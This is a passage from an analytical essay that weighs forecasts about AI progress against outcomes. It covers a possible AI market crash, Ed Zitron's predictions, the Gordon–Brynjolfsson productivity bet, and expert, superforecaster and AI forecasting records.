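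But 97% is the chance that a bubble exists, not that it will burst by a given date. If bubbles have a one-in-three chance of bursting in any year, a 97% chance of being in one implies only about an 8% chance of a burst within 82 days, so someone could accept the study and still find Polymarket's 6% reasonable. The economists also found that financial journalists constantly "cry wolf", which is a problem for Manifold's market because it relies on journalists to recognise the crash.

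### Ed Zitron's predictions of collapse

Ed Zitron, who runs a public relations firm, has become one of the best-known forecasters of an AI crash. His newsletter has more than 80,000 subscribers, and radio shows and podcasts often invite him to explain why he thinks the bubble will burst. In 2026 the programmer and blogger Dan Luu collected Zitron's forecasts in *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?* and compared each with what happened. Luu left out statements that were nonsensical or already false when Zitron made them.

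Luu began by disclosing that he didn't work for an AI laboratory or one of its suppliers, and that he owned AI shares mainly through index funds. He had also reviewed in 2022 the forecasts of well-known futurists, including Kurzweil, and found them generally wrong, so he had checked both sides.

His worked example is a talk from November 2024, in which Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company" and argued that Meta, Google and Microsoft were forcing AI into their products because they no longer knew how to grow. Luu looked up their revenue:

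| Company | 2023 | 2025 | Growth in the first half of 2026, year on year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $135 billion | $201 billion | 30% |
| Alphabet (Google's parent company) | $307 billion | $403 billion | 23% |
| Microsoft | $228 billion | $305 billion | 18% |

Operating profits rose too. Zitron's evidence about Meta was an apparent fall in Facebook users, which seems to be based on traffic estimates from Similarweb, an outside firm. Luu considers such estimates useful only for rough comparisons, and Meta's own figures showed no sustained decline. Luu acknowledged that someone could still say Meta was dying but hadn't died yet, though he thought this would miss the spirit of the claim. Growth figures can make the forecast look foolish, but they can't strictly refute it because it had no date.

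*Ed Zitron's AI Predictions* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Luu's entry on Cursor, a company that makes an AI programming tool. Zitron expected Cursor to sell at a fire-sale price and thought $10 billion was implausibly high, but it sold for $60 billion in 2026. Asked when the AI bubble would pop, Zitron answered, "No later than Q2 2026". Anthropic made a $974 million operating profit in that quarter.

Heer (2026), in *How Accurate Have Ed Zitron’s Predictions Been?*, summarises Luu's findings as one wrong prediction after another, up to November 2025. Most of the later predictions Luu saw were untestable or not yet due. That is a bad record, but counting the misses would overstate the evidence they provide. The Argument's *AI's biggest critic has lost the plot* (2026) links to six occasions on which Zitron suggested that the bubble was about to burst, but these are mostly one repeated mistake, like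 the yearly solar projections. The article's more serious criticism is that he changed his arguments for the same conclusion. In 2024 and 2025 he mostly argued that businesses were getting no value from AI, and in 2026 he put much more weight on other accusations.

Zitron does not appear to have replied to Luu in public. When Vanity Fair asked about his wrong predictions since 2024, he said he had learned a lot since then, according to Heer. In the same interview he estimated that language models, without the "insane financialization", are probably a $30 billion-a-year industry. Anthropic alone had taken in more than that by September. Zitron could answer that much of this money comes from customers spending their investors' cash, and it would probably take a crash to find out whether he is right.

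Zitron (2025) was more careful in *AI Bubble 2027*, where he admitted he was hesitant about timelines and described the bursting of the bubble as a series of events. Big technology companies would pull back, investment would dry up, and AI companies would wither because they could not raise money, go public or find buyers. This forecast would make a good bet if it had thresholds and a date. Zitron would be losing it so far, because Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026 and the big cloud companies are still borrowing to build.

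One reader quoted by Tsai still thinks Zitron is right about the central financial problem. The reader doubts that OpenAI and Anthropic can grow enough to pay for their commitments, because programmers, among their heaviest users, could switch much of their work to cheaper models with downloadable weights. This worry is reasonable given Anthropic's $895 billion of commitments, even though Zitron's predicted dates were wrong.

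His argument about money is decent, but he weakened it by adding claims about capability that are much harder to defend. In December 2024 he said that generative AI products had been "trapped in amber" for over a year, and in January 2026 he said that models were basically the same as a year earlier. Between those two statements, AI reached the gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad.

### What a crash would reveal about capability

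Polymarket's contract would probably have paid "yes" in October 2022, if it had existed then. Nvidia's shares closed about 66% below their record that month, chip shares as a group were down by more than 40%, and ASML and TSMC had each lost more than half their value. Interest rates had risen and demand for computers had slumped. But OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 in August and would release ChatGPT in November, so anyone who took the share prices as evidence that AI was levelling off would have been wrong.

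The AI winter of the 1980s is a more mixed case. Expert systems disappointed buyers partly because of technical limits, since people had to write and maintain the rules by hand. But progress continued elsewhere in AI. Deep Thought beat a grandmaster at chess in 1988, a year after the market for Lisp machines collapsed.

A crash would still be some evidence of a plateau, because investors are more likely to leave if the models stop improving. Suppose the chance of a crash within three years is 60% if capability is levelling off and 20% if it isn't. A crash then favours a plateau by a likelihood ratio of 3, which would raise Ann's probability of a plateau from 25% to 50%. If the crash plainly came from a rise in interest rates, the ratio would be much closer to 1 and her probability should barely change.

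Progress itself could cause a crash. Ellen's main argument was that AI models are becoming a commodity, so companies compete on price and can't recover what they spend. That becomes more likely as cheap models get better. Customers would then have excellent AI while the companies that paid to develop it went bankrupt.

A crash might also cause a plateau. The leading laboratories rely on outside money to keep increasing their training compute, and a large data centre takes two to three years to build. If investors left in 2027, laboratories could keep using the chips already installed, perhaps at lower rents, and the cancelled data centres would start to limit compute only around 2029 or 2030. A bet on capability that ended a year after the crash would therefore miss most of the effect.

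The Bank of England has warned that borrowing for AI is adding to the risks in the financial system. The reader quoted by Tsai also fears that data centres will outrun demand and cause an economic crisis, because so much insurance money and private credit is tied up in them. Polymarket's page lists circular funding among chipmakers and cloud providers as another persistent concern. If companies finance one another's purchases, one failure can leave the others short of money and customers. Companies that build with their own cash can cut back if profits are late, but companies that have borrowed must keep paying their lenders, however good the models are by then.

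## The Gordon–Brynjolfsson bet on productivity growth

Even without a crash, AI could disappoint people if companies pay for it and use it but the economy grows no faster than before. Two economists have made a related bet. Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford predicts that productivity growth in American private nonfarm business "will average over 1.8 percent per year" from the first quarter of 2020 to the last quarter of 2029. Robert Gordon of Northwestern University says it won't.

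Gordon and Brynjolfsson registered the bet with Long Bets for $400, probably the minimum of $200 each, and the Long Now Foundation will judge it if they can't agree.

Productivity here means labour productivity, which is inflation-adjusted output per hour worked. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes it every quarter. The nonfarm business sector leaves out farms, households, nonprofits and general government, and accounts for about 76% of American GDP.

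### Great inventions and the J-curve

Gordon thinks the inventions that did most for growth are behind us. Feler (2021) interviewed him about electricity in *The Rise and Fall and Rise Again of American Growth*. Thomas Edison invented the electric light in 1879, and Manhattan had a power station within three years, but Gordon says the effects took about 40 years to be felt. Manufacturing productivity then shot up in the 1920s. By the measure in Gordon (2018), productivity across the whole economy grew by close to 3% a year from 1920 to 1970, more slowly after 1970, and even more slowly after 2006.

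Computers gave a shorter boost. Gordon told Knowledge at Wharton that their main effect came in the late 1990s and early 2000s, when offices replaced paper and typewriters with screens and spreadsheets. He expects AI to raise productivity too, but doubts that it can automate enough work to make much difference.

That share can matter more than how good the AI is. Suppose AI takes over tasks that fill 5% of all working hours. If it does them ten times faster, work that used to take 100 hours takes 95.5, a productivity gain of 4.7%. If it does them instantly, the gain is still only 5.3%, or about half a percentage point a year over a decade.

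Brynjolfsson starts from the same slowdown. His 2020 paper with Benzell and Rock notes that productivity growth averaged over 2.8% a year in the decade ending in 2005 and then halved. If growth had stayed at the earlier rate, American GDP would have been about $4.2 trillion higher at the end of 2019. But Brynjolfsson thinks the benefits of AI are delayed, because companies have to reorganise before they can benefit from a technology with many uses. He, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson named the resulting pattern the productivity J-curve, in which measured productivity first dips and later rises.

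A firm with 100 workers who each make one unit a day might take ten of them off production for a year to redesign the work around an AI system. Output falls to 90 units a day for the same hours, so measured productivity drops by 10%, because statisticians don't count the redesign as output. The next year all 100 workers return to production and make 1.15 units each. Measured productivity rises by 28%, from 0.9 to 1.15 units per worker, although the firm is only 15% more productive than when it started.

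Gordon and Brynjolfsson agree that electricity took decades to raise productivity. Brynjolfsson told Marketplace the delay was about 30 years, but he expects AI to be much faster because users need no special hardware or skills. If AI also took 30 years, counting from the deep learning advances of the early 2010s, its full benefits would arrive in the early 2040s. Gordon would then win the bet even though Brynjolfsson had been right about the J-curve.

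The J-curve is hard to refute without a deadline, since its supporters can read weak growth as investment and strong growth as the payoff. The bet fixes this by setting a date by which the payoff must appear.

Gordon has also been too optimistic before. In *Revisiting U.S. Productivity Growth over the Past Century* (2010), he forecast that productivity in the same sector would grow 2.05% a year from 2007 to 2027. It actually grew about 1.8% a year on average from the end of 2007 to the third quarter of 2026.

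### Who is ahead

According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), released on 8 December, productivity grew by an average of 2.3% a year from the fourth quarter of 2019 to the third quarter of 2026. That raised output per hour by 16.6% in 6.75 years (1.023^6.75 ≈ 1.166). Growth of 1.8% a year for ten years would raise it by 19.5% (1.018^10 ≈ 1.195). Brynjolfsson therefore wins if output per hour rises by more than another 2.5% over the remaining 3.25 years, or about 0.8% a year. Otherwise Gordon wins.

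This counts the first quarter of 2020 as part of the decade's growth. The bet's wording could also mean growth from that quarter's level, over 9.75 years. Under that reading, the required rate drops to about 0.6% if productivity barely changed during the quarter.

Brynjolfsson is the favourite. If growth falls back to 1.5% a year, its average from 2007 to 2019, it will average 2.0% over the decade. Gordon had argued that 1.8% was a lofty target because growth averaged only 1.1% in the 2010s, but even if growth returned to 1.1%, it would now average 1.9% over the decade. To win, Gordon needs growth about as weak as in 2021 to 2023, when it averaged 0.85% a year, including a fall of 1.5% in 2022.

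The lead is recent, though. The next table repeats the calculation with the figures available at three dates.

| Latest data | Average growth since the end of 2019 | Growth needed for the rest of the decade |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025, as first published | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025, as first published | 2.2% | 1.2% |
| Third quarter of 2026, revised | 2.3% | 0.8% |

At the start of 2026, Brynjolfsson needed growth to match its average from 2007 to 2019, so the bet was close to even. In October 2025, 13 forecasters on the Metaculus question *Will Private Nonfarm business productivity growth average over 1.8 percent per year* (2023) gave him a 48% chance, and by August 2026 a group of 14 on Metaculus gave him 66%. That was before the strong third quarter.

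### Revisions, the pandemic and data centres

Most of the increase from 2.0% to 2.2% in the table came from a correction to old data. In March 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics used new payroll records to lower its estimates of hours worked for the second quarter of 2024 through the third quarter of 2025. Its output estimates stayed the same, so measured productivity went up. Without the correction, the good fourth quarter would have left the average close to 2.0%.

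The Bureau also revises its newest figures quickly. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* reported that productivity in the third quarter of 2026 was 2.1% higher than a year earlier, and the Bureau raised this to 2.4% in December. Brynjolfsson's one-sentence prediction doesn't specify which edition of the figures counts, so if the result is close, the winner could depend on which one is used.

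The pandemic distorted the numbers in a different way. When restaurants and hotels closed, the economy lost many jobs with low output per hour, which raised the average. If a waiter produces $30 an hour and a programmer $90, closing the restaurant raises their average from $60 to $90 without making anybody more productive. The Bureau's figures imply that productivity in 2020 averaged about 4% above its level at the end of 2019.

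The measured growth rate therefore depends heavily on the starting point. Productivity grew by 2.2% a year from the end of 2019 to the end of 2025, but by only about 1.5% a year from the 2020 average to the 2025 average, no faster than before the pandemic. The longer period is fairer because low-wage businesses have reopened and the temporary boost should have disappeared.

Investment in data centres is a more lasting complication, because labour productivity rises when workers get more equipment as well as when they use it better. RAND explains that labour productivity growth is the sum of three components. These are usually more capital per hour worked, a more skilled workforce, and total factor productivity, which is the growth that the first two don't explain.

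To estimate the capital component, economists multiply the growth in capital per hour by capital's share of income. Workers received 52.7% of the sector's output in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since records began in 1947, which leaves about 47% for capital. Suppose new data centres and other equipment raise capital per hour by 3% in a year. That adds 1.4 percentage points to labour productivity growth (0.47 × 3). If labour productivity grows by 2.4%, total factor productivity and skills together account for only one percentage point.

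Brynjolfsson could therefore win largely because companies bought a lot of equipment. A bet on total factor productivity would come closer to testing whether AI lets people produce more from the same resources. But it would be harder to settle, because statisticians have to estimate the stock of capital, and data-centre chips lose value quickly. The J-curve distorts this measure too, since companies' spending on reorganisation doesn't appear in the official capital stock.

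### Is AI visible in the figures?

In early 2026 Brynjolfsson argued in the *Financial Times* that the 2025 data suggested AI was moving from an investment phase into a "harvest phase". He did not claim to have won the bet. A fellow co-founder of Workhelix went further in *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*, conceding only in the subtitle that "probably here" would have been more accurate. Workhelix helps businesses adopt AI, so both have a commercial interest in this view.

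Rock, another co-founder, thinks Brynjolfsson will win. He told the article's author this is because the AI reflected in today's figures is probably the machine learning of the 2010s, and generative AI is still too new to show up. If so, the figures are very weak evidence about the models people now argue over.

Syverson, who helped develop the J-curve, was still undecided in August 2026. His position is stronger than the enthusiasts', because the timing of the productivity gains only loosely matches the spread of generative AI. Productivity growth averaged 2.4% a year from 2023 to 2025, as chatbots spread, compared with 1.5% earlier, but that average is measured from a low point in 2022. The best year was 2024, at 3.0%, yet early in 2025 Goldman Sachs estimated that only about 6% of American companies were using generative AI, and its economist Joseph Briggs called the effects on the whole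 economy "quite negligible".

Recent productivity growth has other possible explanations. In January 2026, The Standard's *US third quarter productivity rises at fastest pace in two years* linked a jump in productivity to heavy investment in AI, which is different from companies getting more done with it. In Marketplace's *Worker productivity is rising, but compensation hasn't kept up* (2026), Matthew Martin of Oxford Economics attributed recent growth to spending on equipment and research, and to workers staying in their jobs longer and getting better at them. But a month earlier, Marketplace's *What continued productivity growth might say about this economy* (2026) had suggested that weak hiring might be holding productivity back. Because a sluggish job market can explain both faster and slower growth, economists can't easily work out how much of the growth is due to AI.

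The latest jump is especially weak evidence. Productivity grew at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest in six years, but third quarters have tended to be strong. In March 2026 the Bureau put third-quarter growth at 5.0% in 2023, 3.7% in 2024 and 5.2% in 2025. It must since have lowered the 2023 and 2025 figures, because 4.9% is now a six-year high. First-quarter growth in the same release was weak, at 0.9%, 0.2% and −0.9%, and it was about 0.3% in 2026, based on the index in FRED's *Nonfarm Business Sector*. The Bureau seasonally adjusts these figures, but the pattern suggests the adjustment may be incomplete. Growth over a full year is a better guide, and it is now 2.4%, barely above the average of 2.2% since 1947.

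Comparing industries would be more informative than watching the national total. If AI is causing the acceleration, productivity growth should rise most where people use AI most, and at about the time they adopt it. Manufacturing has contributed nothing to the acceleration so far, since its productivity fell by 0.1% over the latest year. That is consistent with AI mainly helping office work, but American manufacturing productivity has hardly grown since 2007 anyway.

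### What a win would show

Brynjolfsson is so far ahead that his victory would now be weak evidence about AI's effect on productivity. Suppose he has a 95% chance of winning if AI adds a lot to productivity by 2029, and an 85% chance if it adds almost nothing. His win would then favour a large effect by a likelihood ratio of about 1.1 (95/85), while a win for Gordon would favour almost no effect by a ratio of 3 (15/5). The bet was more informative in its early years, when neither side had a lead.

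Even a win for Gordon would be poor evidence that AI's capabilities had levelled off. *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox*, by Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, reports that the best programs' error rate in labelling photographs fell from over 30% in 2010 to less than 5% in 2016, and to 2.2% soon afterwards. American productivity grew slowly throughout those years, so anyone who judged AI progress by productivity growth would have missed the rise of deep learning.

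The same could happen again with more capable systems. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis would add almost nothing to measured output, because nobody would buy it. A coding agent adds more, but a company that writes software twice as fast may still wait just as long for customers, regulators or its own managers to approve it. Gordon could therefore be right to doubt how much of the economy AI can change, even if its capabilities improve very rapidly.

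## How expert panels, superforecasters and company leaders scored

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, has twice asked many people the same questions about AI. Their answers can help show whether whole groups expect too much or too little of it. A bet shows only what two people thought, and they usually chose each other as opponents.

### The 2022 tournament

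The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, ending just before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, according to Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (2023). Superforecasters are people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitics and economics. Both groups had a claim to know something about humanity's future, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Over four stages, participants made and debated forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics.

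By the autumn of 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes. For four AI questions, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcome.

| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
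| AI's score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts' figure for Olympiad gold is close to Christiano's 8%. The likelihood ratio favours the experts by a factor of between 2 and 4 on each question. Fast progress in language models decided all four questions, so together they are probably not much stronger evidence than one question alone. If they were independent, the four ratios would multiply to about 64 to 1.

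The superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, the experts by more. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from the superforecasters and $3.50 from the experts. Machines removed 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. Experts may be optimistic about the technology they work on, which would have made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate.

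Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's answers was much more accurate, but still didn't beat the trend rule.

### The LEAP panel

The institute's second exercise, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), began in June 2025 and is due to run for at least three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes its first three surveys. The experts were 76 computer scientists, 76 employees of AI companies, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. Sixty superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public answered the same questions.

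Panellists get five or six questions a month. When a question asks for a quantity, they usually estimate the values that the result has a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of falling below. Experts receive about $2,000 a year, plus prizes for accuracy, measured by scoring rules like the Brier score.

Experts who accepted the invitation may differ from those who declined. Employees of leading AI laboratories were 18% of the experts invited but 8% of those who answered. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many worry about AI, were 14% of those invited and 28% of those who answered. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to correct for these imbalances, and the main results barely changed.

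In October 2026 Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who had joined the panel, compared forecasts with outcomes. The next table combines his figures with those from Murphy and colleagues.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Median expert 75% and median member of the public 50%, by the end of 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd 23% by the end of 2026, well above the average for every group | 53% by the end of 2025 |
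| Time horizon at an 80% success rate | Most panellists: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work done with AI's help | Most panellists: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI the most. Experts had done better but had still expected slower progress than occurred. For the most part, only the leaders of AI companies had been too optimistic, and only slightly. His rule of thumb was that something these leaders expected within six months would take six to 18 months.

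The panel's forecasts about Millennium Prize problems were also much too slow. The median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. OpenAI released its Navier–Stokes solution in September 2026. Panellists who gave high probabilities had often cited a January 2025 remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that his company and a team of mathematicians might solve one of the problems within a year or a year and a half. The problem he meant turned out to be Navier–Stokes. Although a rival solved it, 20 months after the remark, panellists who took him seriously forecast better than those who dismissed the remark as corporate talk.

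### The panel's 28% for slow progress

LEAP also asked experts what share of the panel would choose "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" in 2030 as the best description of AI progress. Murphy and colleagues reported the average answers as probabilities, with a 28% chance of "slow" progress, in which AI would stay near its current level until 2030, and a 23% chance of "rapid" progress. But an expert who was certain of moderate progress might still expect a quarter of the panel to call it slow, and would then have answered 25%. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its report after readers pointed this out in the comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

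Even the "slow" scenario described further progress rather than a plateau. In it, AI can do about half of all freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours. That would be a time horizon of roughly eight hours, compared with about two for the best models of mid-2025. METR's corrected estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 passed eight hours in February 2026. The scenario also had people making almost all scientific breakthroughs, which is already a poor description of mathematics.

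### What AI researchers expected

Surveys of AI researchers have moved towards earlier dates for human-level AI, according to the review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), but the shift has not kept pace with AI progress. In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading conferences answered a survey that Todd cites. Their median date for AI solving an open mathematical problem of the Millennium type was about 2054, but AI solved one less than two years after the survey. Under Mullins's 30% rule, the forecast would have counted as correct only if this had happened between about 2045 and 2063.

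The LEAP experts, whose median date fell before 2040, answered only about eight months after the researchers. Their question set a lower bar, since AI only had to help substantially. AI had also just won Olympiad gold, and LEAP paid its panelists for accuracy. Both groups' medians were far off, and the gap of 14 years or more between them shouldn't be read as a change of mind, because the 2026 review lists framing, anchoring and the selection of respondents among the weaknesses of expert surveys.

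Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to forecast the breakthrough in mathematics in July 2025, according to Todd. Todd notes that Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy".

### Ajeya Cotra's revisions

Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster who now works at METR, has made her forecasts unusually easy to check. In January 2026 she published median forecasts for the end of the year on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. They were a time horizon of 24 hours, a score of 169 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and a combined yearly revenue rate of $110 billion for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. She gave a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research by then.

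Within weeks, METR estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. Of the 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, it could solve 14 at least some of the time. In a follow-up on Planned Obsolescence (2026), Cotra wrote that 24 hours was already much too conservative and that she now expected over 100 hours, if anyone could still measure it. The index reached 174 in November. Her revenue figure also looks low, since two of the three companies had reached $100 billion by July.

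A year earlier, Cotra had instead overestimated nearly every benchmark score for 2025. She had underestimated revenue, expecting it to reach $17 billion, a little over half the actual figure.

Cotra had also given AI about an 80% chance of managing each of five tasks by the end of 2026, and about a 20% chance for each of five harder ones. She reviewed these forecasts in August in another Planned Obsolescence post (2026). AI had beaten a Pokémon game and solved the hardest problem of the 2026 Olympiad, and it could probably produce a crude visual novel. Of the harder tasks, it had arguably managed only one, producing mathematics worth publishing in a top journal, and planning a wedding was still far off.

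Cotra judged that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. But her probabilities implied that AI would complete about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones by December, and by August it had completed about three easier tasks and one harder one. Her probabilities may turn out to be quite well calibrated. The scoring is also open to dispute, because she delegated much of it to two AI models and overruled them in places.

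### Forecasts that were too fast

People who predict AGI within a year have a poor record. In December 2024, Elon Musk wrote that AI was increasingly likely to surpass any single human by the end of 2025. He put the chance that it would exceed all humans combined by 2030 at about 100%. Taylor rated an earlier version of the 2025 forecast "mostly false", but acknowledged that AI's uneven abilities make it hard to judge.

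The programmer Victor Taelin offered to bet up to $100,000 that his company would have AGI by the end of 2025. He defined AGI as a program that could prove theorems in a proof assistant as well as he could. His company didn't build one in time, but OpenAI and Anthropic probably had systems that good within another year. A bet that any company would meet his definition by the deadline would therefore have lost narrowly, though most people would say that AGI still hasn't arrived.

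Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Taylor judged this false in any sense that mattered. In July 2026, Wiblin reported Anthropic's claim that its model Claude wrote 80% of the company's code (*What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*). That is below 90% even at a company that builds coding agents, and the share is presumably lower elsewhere.

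Forecasts about jobs have done worst. In 2025 a popular AI commentator said an AI agent would replace half of all white-collar jobs after six more months of improvement, which did not happen. Other forecasts can't be judged yet. In May 2025 Amodei said unemployment could rise to 10–20% within one to five years, and that August Musk endorsed a user's estimate that AI and robots would replace all jobs by 2030. The median LEAP expert expected American white-collar employment to grow by 2% between January 2025 and the end of 2030, compared with 6.8% if the recent trend continued. Todd notes that AI has had no large effect on employment or output so far, as most forecasters had expected.

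*Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the anonymous site AI Forecast Ledger, counts the Olympiad medal as the only success among five settled forecasts. The site deliberately collects the loudest claims, so its 20% success rate is weak evidence about company leaders in general. Todd's more favorable verdict also depends on which claims are included. It is fair for forecasts of revenue and test scores, but hard to defend for Musk's forecasts or those about jobs. Leaders rarely give probabilities, so nobody can settle the matter by computing a Brier score.

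### Why so many forecasts were too low

In early 2025, forecasters could see that progress had sped up, but not whether the faster pace would last. Todd often put his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. Time horizons had doubled every seven months until the middle of 2024, and then about every four months. Over 18 months, the old pace multiplies the horizon by 6 and the new one by 23. A forecaster who splits the difference expects a factor of about 12, which is about half the actual increase if the faster pace continues. Cotra did much the same in January 2026, when she raised her median only slightly above the long-run trend.

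If both trends seemed equally likely, a forecast between them was a fair summary of the evidence. But everyone who hedged this way would miss in the same direction, whichever trend held.

Todd also admits to misreading test scores. On a hard test, a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. If a score rises from 2% to 4% in four months, someone who expects it to keep gaining two points every four months would forecast 8% at the end of the first year, while someone who expects it to keep doubling would forecast 16%. The doubling rule works only for low scores, since it would give 128% after two years.

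Forecasters may also have relied on base rates from slower fields. Superforecasters built their records largely on geopolitics, where most things stay the same for a few years, and predicting no change was hard to beat in the 2022 tournament. One LEAP panellist wrote that radical change in major systems "just takes longer than 4-5 years". That rule is sensible for hospitals and power grids but works badly for AI test scores, which can jump as soon as a company releases a new model.

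Mood may have added to the problem. Wiblin recalls that many people had become pessimistic about AI agents by October 2025, and that he made a video explaining why experts now expected AGI later. Much better coding agents came out while he was finishing it.

### How far to trust the finding

Not every forecaster underestimated the pace of AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reviews forecasts that 421 survey respondents, most of them early in AI careers, made around the start of 2025. Half of them expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030.

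| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

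The forecasters were nearly right about FrontierMath, too high on one benchmark and too low on two. Months later, Todd forecast 32% on the same test for a year further ahead. Todd's "almost everyone" is therefore too strong for benchmarks, although even these enthusiasts predicted only half of the revenue.

At least one of LEAP's apparent misses may come from bad data. The institute told panellists that AI assisted 2% of working hours, and they expected about 4% by the end of 2025. The economists behind that baseline later revised it to a range with a midpoint of 4.1%. If the outcome of 5.7% is comparable with the revised figure, use grew by about 40%. Panellists, who had forecast a doubling, would then have overestimated growth, and their forecast would have been too low only because the baseline was. The revenue survey also had an outdated baseline, but Epoch AI calculates that correcting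 it would have raised a typical bullish forecast only to about $19 billion, which would still have been a miss.

The timing of Todd's comparison also makes it more likely to find underestimates. If a forecast says models will score 75% by 2030, a higher score in 2026 already shows that it was too low, but a forecast that is too high can't be proved wrong until the deadline. For example, LEAP's median expert expected driverless cars to provide 20% of American ride-hailing trips in 2030. If that is far too high, nobody will know until then.

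The questions are also far from independent, because most of the comparison covers about 18 months in which one technique, training models to reason, worked very well. A long list of misses can therefore look damning when it reflects a single mistake about the trend. Suppose a forecaster gives the fast trend a 40% chance and sets ten forecasts below it. All ten outcomes would exceed the forecasts about once in 10,000 tries if they were independent, but 40% of the time if the trend determined every one.

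Forecasters can be scored only on what somebody measures, and AI improves fastest at work a computer can check. Cotra acknowledges that she chose tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which favours AI. Wiblin stresses how much worse models do at messy work such as running a shop. A fair sample of what people hoped or feared from AI would probably include many more forecasts that were too high.

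The errors on mathematics and revenue are too large for these objections to explain fully. The ranking of the groups is less certain. Murphy and colleagues found that experts and superforecasters mostly agreed, and on the scenario question the public gave "rapid" progress slightly more weight than the experts did.

### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems can now answer such questions themselves. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares their forecasts with people's. In October 2025, the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model (lower is better). The gap had probably closed by July 2026, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

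Metaculus runs a similar contest. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points a question, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The lead had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the professionals still individually beat every AI system.

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, objects in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that the questions settled so far are mostly short-term and rich in data, which favors machines. The company has a commercial interest in saying so, but the objection is relevant here because predicting when AI progress will level off is a long-term question with little data.

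Forecasters have already missed on a much shorter-term question about AI. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem that year. One miss proves little, but Alexander reports that both groups have underestimated AI every year, and calls the field "a forecasting anomaly".

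Many forecasts of a plateau are also conditional, such as forecasts of whether capability would level off if investors withdrew. The institute found about a year ago that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander spoke to expected gradual improvement and thought the systems were still behind the best superforecasters at conditional forecasting.

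In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters with an excellent record on ordinary questions gave AI only a 2.3% chance of Olympiad gold. Participants' short-range accuracy also had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks, so it was little help in deciding whose long-range forecasts to believe. AI systems that match superforecasters on elections and share prices have now shown a similar weakness in forecasting AI. They may forecast next quarter's chip sales very well, but their dates for a plateau probably deserve no more trust than the superforecasters' do.

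Forecasters could correct for past errors by raising all their estimates of AI progress. That would have helped in 2026, but it would also make them slower to notice a plateau, because they would be assuming that progress will keep beating expectations.
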